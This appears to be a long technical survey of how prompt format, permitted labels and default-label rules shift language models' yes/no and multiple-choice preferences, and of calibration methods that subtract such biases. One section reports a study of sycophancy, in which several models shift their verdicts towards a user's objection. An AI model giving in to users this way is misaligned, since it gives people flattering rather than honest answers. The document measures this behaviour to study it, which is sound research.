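
How often a model abstains can depend much more on the model than on whether a correct answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) added an abstention option to multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, whereas ChatGPT Astra, from the same developer, abstained 63.0% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

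Some methods measure uncertainty by how a model responds to an added option to abstain. *Second Guess* (2026) asks a four-option question twice, adding "I don't know" the second time, and counts any change of answer as an abstention. This also catches answers that switch from one wrong option to another. On yes/no questions, however, the method would be affected by the imbalance that Song and colleagues found. For Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, it would count at least 25% of correct "no" answers to known questions as abstentions, but may count as few as 7% of correct "yes" answers.

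This imbalance could make a model look biased towards "yes". *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested three models, including Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1, on yes/no search queries and excluded uncertain answers. Accuracy was above 77% when the correct answer was "yes" and below 65% when it was "no". If the models expressed uncertainty mainly where they would otherwise have said "no", the exclusion would remove many queries they would have answered correctly and lower the accuracy on "no" items. The models may also favor "yes" on such queries, since Hasan and colleagues found that some newer models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". Asking the same queries with and without allowing uncertain answers would show how much of the difference comes from the abstentions.

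## Instructions that restrict the permitted labels

Many of the tests so far used a forced choice, which restricts the model to the listed labels so that it can't hedge or refuse. The instruction's wording can also make one label seem like the safe choice, as when annotation guidelines assign unclear cases to "Other".

Restricting the answer to "yes" or "no" may reveal a preference the model already had or create a new one. If the model favored "no" without the restriction and the log-odds of "no" over "yes" stay the same with it, the restriction only revealed the preference. If the log-odds change, the restriction created at least part of the preference.

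### Prompts, scores and blocked tokens

An instruction in the prompt is part of the input, so it can shift the log-odds between the labels, and the model may not follow it. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) told three open models to answer "using ONLY the letter" of an option, but Mistral 7B kept writing out the whole option after the letter. On a scale with only the values 1 and 2, it occasionally answered "3" and added that there was no difference.

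Restricted scoring, which only rescales the label probabilities as in the lease example, leaves the log-odds unchanged, so it can only reveal a preference.

Restricted decoding blocks every token that could not continue one of the labels while the model writes. If each label is a single token, greedy decoding then picks the same label as restricted scoring. With longer labels, the two can disagree. Suppose a model has to call a comment "hateful" or "not hateful" and would, if free to write anything, start as follows:

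| Start of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "hateful" | 0.20 |
| "not hateful" | 0.10 |
| "not enough context" | 0.40 |
| anything else | 0.30 |

Restricted scoring makes "hateful" twice as likely as "not hateful". Restricted decoding gives the opposite answer because it compares first words, and "not" has a total probability of 0.50 against 0.20 for "hateful". Most of that 0.50 comes from an answer beginning "not enough", which expresses uncertainty. Because "enough" is blocked, the model writes "not hateful" instead. Using single letters as labels would avoid the problem.

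The four studies in this section all restrict answers through the prompt, and in any of them that restriction could have created the preferences measured. None of them tests questions without evidence while varying only how strict the instruction is, for example by comparing the log-odds under "Answer yes or no" and "Answer ONLY yes or no". In every case something else changes too, such as the guidance, the list of options or the room for reasoning.

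### Adding or removing "other"

Suppose a company has a model sort 100 customer comments into "complaint", "praise" and "other". Fifteen are clear complaints, 25 are clear praise, and 60 are too vague to judge, such as "OK then". For each vague comment, the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.30, "praise" 0.25 and "other" 0.45. The company then removes "other" from the list, and we assume this only rescales the remaining two probabilities.

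| Permitted labels | Complaint | Praise | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "other", greedy decoding | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Without "other", greedy decoding | 75 | 25 | – |
| Without "other", sampling (average) | 48 | 52 | – |

Praise outnumbers complaints when "other" is on the list, but complaints outnumber praise three to one when it is removed. The log-odds of "complaint" against "praise" on the vague comments are log(0.30/0.25), or 0.18, in every row. This preference is slight, but without "other" it makes "complaint" the most likely label, so greedy decoding assigns it to all 60 vague comments.

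Now suppose the company keeps "other" and adds the sentence "If in doubt, choose 'other'". The model then also gives "other" to 20 of the 40 clear comments, which brings the total number of "other" answers to 80. The comments and labels are unchanged, so the added sentence caused those 20 answers.

### Guidelines with a default label

In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) suspect that a sentence of this kind distorted the annotation of Bengali social media comments. They collected more than 58,000 comments from six platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled them for topic (eight labels), sentiment (three), and hate speech and sarcasm (yes or no for each). Each model labelled a quarter of the comments, and all four labelled a shared 20%.

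The guidelines prescribed "Other", "Neutral", "No" and "No" for comments that were very ambiguous or lacked context. The prompt also asked the models to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. Human annotators labelled 500 of the comments under the same guidelines, and the table shows how many received each default label.

| Default label | Humans | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
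| Topic: "Other" | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment: "Neutral" | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hate speech: "No" | 454 | 491 | 489 | 490 | 474 |
| Sarcasm: "No" | 465 | 488 | 498 | 493 | 467 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used every default more often than the humans did. Gemini labeled two comments sarcastic, while the humans labeled 35. On average, the four models missed 80% of the comments that humans had called hateful and 75% of those they had called sarcastic.

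The models' agreement with each other could hide this. Nearly all their sarcasm labels were "no", but Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was −0.001. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If annotators each say "no" to a random 97% of comments, any two of them will agree on about 94% of comments by chance (0.97² + 0.03²), so an observed agreement of 94% gives a kappa of zero. When one of the four models called a comment sarcastic, the other three almost always disagreed. Kappa was higher for hate speech (0.39), topic (0.41) and sentiment (0.56), so the models were responding to something in the comments on those tasks.

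Models trained on such labels can learn to give the same constant answer. Pramanik and colleagues trained several and tested three of them against the human sarcasm labels. The three scored 93% or 94% accuracy and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of 0.48. Always answering "no" would score 93% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.48.

Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the default rule causes the collapse, but their design doesn't isolate its effect because every annotator, human or model, was given the rule. The rule alone doesn't determine the result, since annotators who shared it used the defaults at different rates. The humans used them less than three of the models did. Claude used "Other" and "Neutral" far less than the humans and labelled 231 comments negative, compared with the humans' 90.

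There are other possible causes. The models may understand Bengali sarcasm poorly, and Pramanik and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models reluctant to call content hateful. The models also received whole files of comments rather than one comment at a time, which may have encouraged shortcuts. It is also unclear how much the models overused "Other" for topic and "Neutral" for sentiment. Across the full collection, these made up 52% of the models' topic labels and 65% of their sentiment labels, close to the humans' 58% and 63% in the sample.

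The study therefore does not show whether the instruction created the preference for the defaults or revealed an existing one. Running the same models on the same comments without the default rule would help answer this.

### Questions with no valid option

*Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that wording matters. This study, separate from the tests of the "Unknown" option described earlier, tested five models, all since superseded, on the same questions under several instructions. In one set of multiple-choice questions, a third had one correct option, a third had several and a third had none.

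The full prompt asked the model to consider whether the facts were sufficient and to reply "No correct answer" if no option was right. The short prompt gave only the question, the facts and the options, followed by "Please respond with only the option number(s)." The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, first under the full prompt and then under the short one.

| Model | One correct option | No correct option |
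|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62% → 73% | 12% → 1% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 93% | 29% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 75% | 5% → 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% → 89% | 7% → 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% → 91% | 18% → 4% |

Under the short prompt, the models almost never rejected all the options. But they rarely did so under the full prompt either, even though it told them how. Most of the preference for choosing an option therefore existed already, and the short prompt removed most of the exceptions. (Claude's jump from 13% to 89% is hard to interpret, because about a third of its replies under the full prompt contained none of the expected phrases and a second model had to classify them.)

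The short prompt dropped both the guidance and the permission to reject every option, so the loss of either could explain the difference. Ling and colleagues also tested a prompt in which a model had rewritten the instructions, changing the guidance but keeping the permission. With this prompt, the five models correctly rejected all the options on 5% to 19% of the questions without a valid one, and every model did so more often than with the short prompt. This suggests that the permission matters, although the rewritten guidance could have helped too.

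A model may keep using a label that the prompt leaves off the list. In a second set of 1,240 logic questions, half were undecidable, and the full prompt offered "proven", "disproved" and "cannot be determined". When Ling and colleagues removed the last option and asked for "1 or 2", GPT-3.5 mostly complied, and its share of "cannot be determined" answers on the undecidable questions fell from 76% to 8%. The other four models still gave such answers on 48% to 87% of the undecidable questions, and GPT-4o and Claude did so more often than when the option was listed. Ling and colleagues classified most replies by searching for keywords, so some of these replies may only have mentioned uncertainty. Still, omitting a label from the prompt is clearly a weaker restriction than blocking its tokens.

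A suggestion in the prompt had a much larger effect. Ling and colleagues extended the full multiple-choice prompt with a warning that most options in such questions are typically wrong and that most similar questions have at most one correct answer. GPT-3.5 then rejected all the options on 100% of the questions with no correct option, up from 12%, but its accuracy on questions with one correct option fell from 62% to 11%. Gemini's share of correct rejections rose from 18% to 85%, while its accuracy on questions with one correct option fell from 85% to 65%. Claude's share of correct rejections stayed at 7%.

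The questions and permitted answers were the same in both conditions, so the wording created the new fallback answer. A default rule could plausibly have the same effect on annotation models, but the comparison is loose because the warning was about which answers are usually right, while the Bengali guidelines only covered what to do in unclear cases.

### Open answers without evidence

Merzlyakova and colleagues compared restricted and open answers on questions that give no evidence for an answer. The questions came from BBQ, a collection designed to detect social stereotypes. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths lesson to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. Some versions include a clue, but 180 of the 360 questions in the study do not, and the correct answer to those is "unknown".

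In the closed format, the models chose a letter for the male, the female or "unknown". In the open format, they saw no options and wrote their own answer, which another model then assigned to one of the three. The study's bias score for questions without a clue is

score = (share of answers other than "unknown") × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

where the stereotyped share is the proportion of those other answers that fit the stereotype. Solving for it gives the last two columns of the table.

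| Model | "Unknown", closed | "Unknown", open | Stereotyped share, closed | Stereotyped share, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 97.5% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 80.8% | 66% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0% | 66.3% | 76% | 64% |

Mistral and Llama declined to name anyone much more often in the open format, where they could write freely, than in the closed format. Merzlyakova and colleagues describe this as the consistent pattern, but Gemma declined less often in the open format. Mistral was the most biased of the three models in the closed format and the least biased in the open one.

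When Mistral and Llama named someone in the open format, they chose the stereotyped person at least as often as in the closed format, so the closed format did not create the direction of their bias. It made them guess more often, which exposed a preference that mostly didn't show in their open answers. This comparison is less certain for Mistral, which named someone in only about 90 of its 3,600 open answers, and these may come from the questions where its stereotypes are strongest.

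The closed format increased guessing even though "unknown" was on the list, so a restriction can discourage an answer that it explicitly permits. The order of the options also affected how often the models chose "unknown". Mistral chose it 83% of the time when it came first and 52% when it came between the female and male options. Llama also chose it most often when it came first, while Gemma chose it most often when it came last.

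Asking for an explanation also affected the answers. The closed prompt told models not to explain, whereas half the open prompts asked for an explanation. Gemma answered "unknown" to 78% of the open questions when asked to explain and 55% when not. The fairest comparison for Gemma is therefore between the closed prompt, at 79%, and the open prompts that didn't ask for an explanation, at 55%. This is an even larger difference in the unexpected direction.

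The open figures may overstate how often models detected that the evidence was missing, because the classifying model counted refusals, answers such as "neither" and some off-topic replies as "unknown". Merzlyakova and colleagues checked a random sample and found that most were genuine expressions of uncertainty, with occasional errors.

Removing the "unknown" label does not always make models repeat one answer. In a third format, the models rated their agreement with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math". On questions that contained no clue, between 22% and 35% of the ratings strongly favored the stereotype, but the average bias was close to zero because other ratings were equally strong in the opposite direction.

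### "Yes" and "no" when a user objects

A restricted format can also change how a model appears to respond to disagreement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user. The models judged whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. A user then objected, for example by saying they were fairly confident in the opposite verdict, and asked again. In a control version, the user made the same request without objecting.

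For the second answer, the open format let the model write freely but required a last line with the verdict "wrong" or "acceptable". In the yes/no format, the question was either whether the action was wrong or whether it was acceptable. Both formats required a verdict, so this comparison, unlike the BBQ one, concerns the answer words and not refusals.

Huang and Zhang measured yes/no bias with a polarity flip, adding up the excess of "yes" answers across the two opposite questions. Without an objection, the bias was at most 6.6 percentage points in either direction. They then tested ten of the models with eight critical user messages and one supportive one. The bias moved clearly towards "no" in 37 of the 90 combinations of model and message, and towards "yes" in nine. The largest shift was 26.4 points towards "no", for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user claimed to be certain.

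Someone who asked only one of the two questions would mistake part of this shift for a change of opinion. If the 26.4 points were split evenly, "yes" would become 13.2 points less likely for each question. The model would then seem more lenient to someone who asked only whether the action was wrong, and stricter to someone who asked only whether it was acceptable.

The objection might only have revealed an existing preference for "no" by making the model's verdict less certain. Huang and Zhang tested this with arithmetic questions for which the answers to both wordings could still shift. In all six models tested this way, answers shifted towards "no" more when users stated an opposing opinion than when they only disputed the answer. A fixed preference would not easily explain this difference unless one kind of objection made the models less certain than the other. The format and the objection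 therefore probably combined to produce part of the bias.

In the open format, models that gave in more often to an opposing opinion were no more likely to give in to a bare challenge such as "I don't think your answer is right" (average rank correlation −0.01). In the yes/no format, the correlation was 0.65. Some of that increase comes from the shift towards "no", which counts as giving in whenever it reverses the model's first verdict. When Huang and Zhang used only the questions where giving in meant answering "yes", the correlation fell to 0.34.

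## Subtracting the fallback from the scores

Wording, option order and a user's objection can all change how strongly a model prefers a label, so it is hard to write a prompt that leaves no preference. Another approach is to keep the prompt, measure the preference and remove it from the scores before choosing an answer. Researchers call this calibration, although the word more often means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.

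For each label y, the corrected score is

s(y) = log P(y | input) − r(y)

where r(y) is a reference value, an estimate of the log-probability that the label would get from an input without evidence. The answer is the label with the highest corrected score. On yes/no questions, only the difference between the two reference values matters. Raw scores change from "no" to "yes" at log-odds of zero, and the correction moves that point to r(yes) − r(no).

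### Where the reference comes from

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate r. Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration, which keeps the prompt and its worked examples but replaces the test input with something empty, such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability for the real input by its probability for the empty one, which is the same as subtracting their logarithms. With one negative and one positive film review as the worked examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". After calibration, "Positive" wins in this prompt only if its probability for the real input is above 61.8%.

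The gains could be large. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no worked examples. The gain also depended on the filler used as the empty input. On a sentiment test, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the filler, and 79.4% with "the man."

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) started from a different problem, which is that a language model divides its probability among all the ways to phrase an answer, including those that are not on the list of options. If the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water, the correct option "Whirlpool bath" may get little probability because "Bathtub", which is not an option, takes so much of it. The paper takes the option's log-probability after the question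 and subtracts its log-probability after a short generic string such as "? the answer is:". The corrected score measures how much the question raises the probability of the option. The subtraction also removes a preference for "yes" or "no".

An empty input can accidentally contain evidence. In tests that compare two sentences, the template puts "N/A" in both places, and the two identical strings look like a match. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) suspect that this is why contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Their own method, which uses each label's average log-probability over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs, scored 82.5%. About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate.

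RBCorr, by Bhatt and Ivanova, is the newest of the four methods. It also averages over real inputs, but takes them from a small labeled set with the same number of items for each label.

### Three leases and a missing one

Suppose a model answers one question about each of three leases and gives "no" the higher probability every time. When "N/A" replaces the lease and question, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 and "no" 0.40, so the reference log-odds are log(0.10/0.40), or −1.39.

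| Question | P(yes) | P(no) | Raw log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the tenant sublet? | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | +0.98 | Yes |
| May the tenant keep a dog? | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.92 | +0.47 | Yes |
| Does the landlord pay for repairs? | 0.04 | 0.64 | −2.77 | −1.39 | No |

The raw scores already reflected the evidence, since the first question's log-odds were well above the third's. The correction adds 1.39 to all three, which moves two above zero but doesn't change their order or the distances between them.

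Now suppose the same model gets a fourth question, but the lease is missing. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.11 and "no" 0.42, so the raw log-odds are −1.34 and the corrected log-odds are +0.05. The correction removes the preference for "no" but leaves almost no preference for either answer. The corrected probability of "yes" is 51%, so greedy decoding outputs an unqualified "yes".

This could be worse for the user, because twenty identical "no" answers at least look suspicious. After the correction, small differences in wording put some of the twenty scores above zero and others below, so the answers vary as they would if the model had read the lease. Batch calibration almost guarantees a mix of answers when all the items in the batch lack evidence, because it centers their scores on zero.

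A developer could instead have the system say "I don't know" when the corrected log-odds are close to zero. This requires no abstention training, but the developer still has to choose a threshold, preferably by testing the same questions with and without their documents. The corrected log-odds would also be close to zero if the lease contained equally strong evidence for both answers.

The near tie also depends on a well-chosen reference. If the model's log-odds without the lease were −0.69 rather than −1.34, the same correction would give +0.70, changing the fallback answer from "no" to "yes". This is a realistic risk because models can respond differently to blank, irrelevant and missing inputs.

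Published results show the same limit. Without worked examples, PaLM 2-S scored 49.3% on QNLI before batch calibration and 49.6% after it. With one example per label, it scored above 80%. Its label scores without examples apparently did not distinguish the two kinds of item, so the correction had nothing to uncover. In their main test of collapsed label pairs, Guo and Yuan restored balance but not always accuracy. When they repeated the test with three new pairs, batch calibration rebalanced the answers in all 298 collapsed conditions but restored accuracy in only 207.

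Subtraction also doesn't help a model that tends to score items in the wrong order. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time because it tends to give higher scores to the wrong items. Moving the threshold raises its accuracy to 50% at best. The paper's method also multiplies the log-odds by a factor learned from the worked examples in the prompt, and a negative factor reverses the order. On SST-5, a sentiment test with five labels, the method raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 25% to 44%. Multiplication cannot help with a missing lease, because the log-odds still contain no information about it.

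### How the methods compare on newer models

Most of the early results come from GPT-3 and PaLM 2, which are long out of date. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 newer open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, half base models and half instruction-tuned. They used ten datasets: four with yes/no questions, two with three labels and four with the options A to D. RBCorr took its reference from 100 items, and they repeated each test with 100 random selections. Larger reference sets of up to 1,000 items added little accuracy.

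They compared RBCorr with contextual and batch calibration on the two smaller Llama models. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results for each dataset.

| Labels and model | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, base | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Yes/no, instruction-tuned | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Three labels, base | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
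| Three labels, instruction-tuned | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Four options, base | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Four options, instruction-tuned | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The largest gain was on bAbI, where RBCorr added 28.9 points to the base model's 59.0%. Batch calibration added 26.5 points there without using any labels. This 2.4-point difference between the methods matters less than the larger difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

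Much of what looks like better reasoning after instruction tuning in the uncorrected scores comes from a weaker preference for one label. On bAbI, the instruction-tuned Llama leads the base model by 27.6 points before correction and by only 0.8 points after it. On the other three yes/no datasets, its lead is 4.6 to 9.1 points before correction and at most 3.0 points after it, and the base model ends up slightly ahead on two of them.

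Bhatt and Ivanova recommend using the correction as a diagnostic. If accuracy rises, the bias was hiding an ability the model had, and if it doesn't, the errors probably have another cause. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, applies contextual and batch calibration to test whether label bias explains a model's one-sided predictions.

On four-option questions, the Llama models had little bias to remove, so even a perfect correction could not have gained much. Contextual calibration lowered the base model's results by 9.5 to 14.0 points, depending on the dataset. It also added bias, raising the total variation distance on the humanities questions from 0.125 to 0.534, out of a possible 0.75.

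Bhatt and Ivanova do not explain these losses. One possible cause is the prompt, whose two worked examples have the answers C and B. When "N/A" replaces the question, the model may favor those letters much more than it does with a real question. Subtracting that preference would then penalize C and B on every item. Changing the answers in the examples would test this.

Subtracting the score for a content-free input can also correct too little. Guo and Yuan examined the 38 most extreme collapses in their main test and compared the log-odds for content-free inputs with the average log-odds for real sentences. In 18 cases, the content-free value was less than 55% of the average, and subtracting it never restored a balanced mix of answers. Subtraction did restore the balance in four of the five cases where the value was at least 80% of the average.

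### Corrections rarely transfer

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether developers could measure a correction once and reuse it. They took the reference values from one setting and applied them in another that differed only in model, prompt format or dataset. The new models came from the same family, and the new datasets had the same type of question. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy achieved by a correction measured in the new setting.

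| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 22% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10% | 0.0 points |

The success rates may make transfer look worse than it is. When a setting's own correction gains almost no accuracy, as with the instruction-tuned Llama on some datasets, whether transfer keeps 80% of that gain is largely chance. But the averages in the last column do not depend on the 80% rule, and they are also poor. Using reference values from another model or another prompt format slightly increased the bias on average.

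These results are further evidence that a model does not have one fixed preference for "yes" or "no". Developers therefore need to measure the reference again after updating the model or changing the prompt. Some systems choose new worked examples for every question, so the preference can change each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that estimating the preference separately for each question can take too much computation to be practical, while ignoring the changes can make the correction less accurate.

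### When the labels are not equally common

Batch calibration estimates a model's bias as its average score over real inputs, but that average also reflects the evidence in those inputs, so it shifts when one answer is correct more often than the other. Suppose an unbiased model gives log-odds of +2 when the correct answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". If 90% of the correct answers are "no", the average is −1.6. Subtracting this average changes −2 to −0.4, and an item with slightly weaker evidence, at −1, becomes a "yes" at +0.6.

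This may have happened in one of Zhou and colleagues' tests. On CommitmentBank, a set of 56 items with three labels, batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 85.7% to 67.9% when the prompt had no worked examples. The labels appear to be very uneven. When Holtzman and colleagues chose answers by the reference value alone, which gives the same label every time, four GPT-3 models all scored 8.9%, or 5 out of 56. A correction that pushes the three labels towards equal shares would use such a rare label too often. But Zhou and colleagues don't explain the drop. With one example per label, the same correction raised accuracy on this set from 45.7% to 78.2%.

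A balanced reference set avoids the problem. In the example above, the scores for equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items would average zero, so RBCorr would correctly leave the scores unchanged. This requires some labelled data, though 100 items is not many. Zhou and colleagues instead multiply the reference by an adjustable strength and choose the value that works best on labelled items. This raised accuracy on CommitmentBank from 75.0% to 83.9%, but raised the average over all 13 tests by only one point.

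A more serious objection is that subtracting the reference may remove useful information. If most leases in a collection forbid subletting, a model's lean towards "no" is reasonable. In the lease example, the reference log-odds were −1.39, which would be appropriate for a collection where 80% of the answers are "no".

In BoolQ, 62% of the answers are "yes". The smallest GPT-3 model that Holtzman and colleagues tested was 58.5% accurate using its raw scores and 53.5% accurate after the correction. Choosing by the reference alone meant always answering "yes", which was 62.2% accurate.

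However, a model's preference is an unreliable source for a base rate. For the largest GPT-3 model, the reference alone gave "no" every time and scored 37.8%, and here the correction helped, raising accuracy from 62.5% to 64.0%. The better approach is to subtract the model's preference and add the measured base rate. The equation that Gundem and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule keeps these as separate terms:

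corrected log-odds = raw log-odds − reference log-odds + log [share of "yes" / share of "no"]

The shares of each answer must come from labelled cases like those the system will handle. If the lease is missing, the corrected scores then favor the more common answer. Greedy decoding therefore still gives one answer every time, but that answer is now a guess based on leases in general.

### Models that do not show their probabilities

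These corrections all need the probability of each label, which many commercial services do not provide. For models without these probabilities, Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating the bias by sampling answers at a high temperature, but warn that this may be less precise.

A high temperature helps when one answer is rare, because it makes that answer appear more often in the samples. Suppose a model answers "yes" 1% of the time and "no" 99%, which gives log-odds of −4.6. At a temperature of 1, a hundred samples would contain no "yes" about 37% of the time, and then the log-odds cannot be calculated. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds to −2.3, so "yes" makes up about 9% of the yes/no answers, and doubling the measured log-odds recovers the original value. But a high temperature also produces more replies that are neither "yes" nor "no". This affects every question, because the correction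 needs the log-odds of each item as well as the reference.

Some services hide the probabilities but let developers add a constant to a token's logit. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) learns a fixed set of such constants from sampled outputs alone, for example to make a model's answers shorter. The same control could in principle correct a yes/no bias, because adding a constant to the logit of "yes" is equivalent to subtracting a reference. A developer could raise the constant until the model answers "yes" to half the items in a balanced set. However, the service adds the constant at every generated token, so this would work best for one-word replies.

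Other methods need only text. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models are biased when asked to simulate coin flips, and reduced the bias with verbalized rejection sampling, in which the model accepts or rejects proposed flips. The task measures whether a model produces the right mix of random outcomes, so the result is not evidence that the procedure would improve answers to questions.

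The same paper raises a problem that remains even when the probabilities are visible. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final label depends on the reasoning it wrote. A model that has written "the lease does not mention pets, so the tenant may not keep one" will give "no" a probability close to 100%. Any bias entered earlier, when the model treated the lease's silence as a prohibition, so subtracting a constant from the final label's score would hardly affect it.

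For such models, the most practical option is probably to ask the question in both positive and negative forms. If the model answers "no" to both, the answers cancel out, much as the correction leaves a near tie when the lease is missing. But the user can see that the two answers conflict, whereas a corrected score of +0.05 appears to them as an ordinary "yes".
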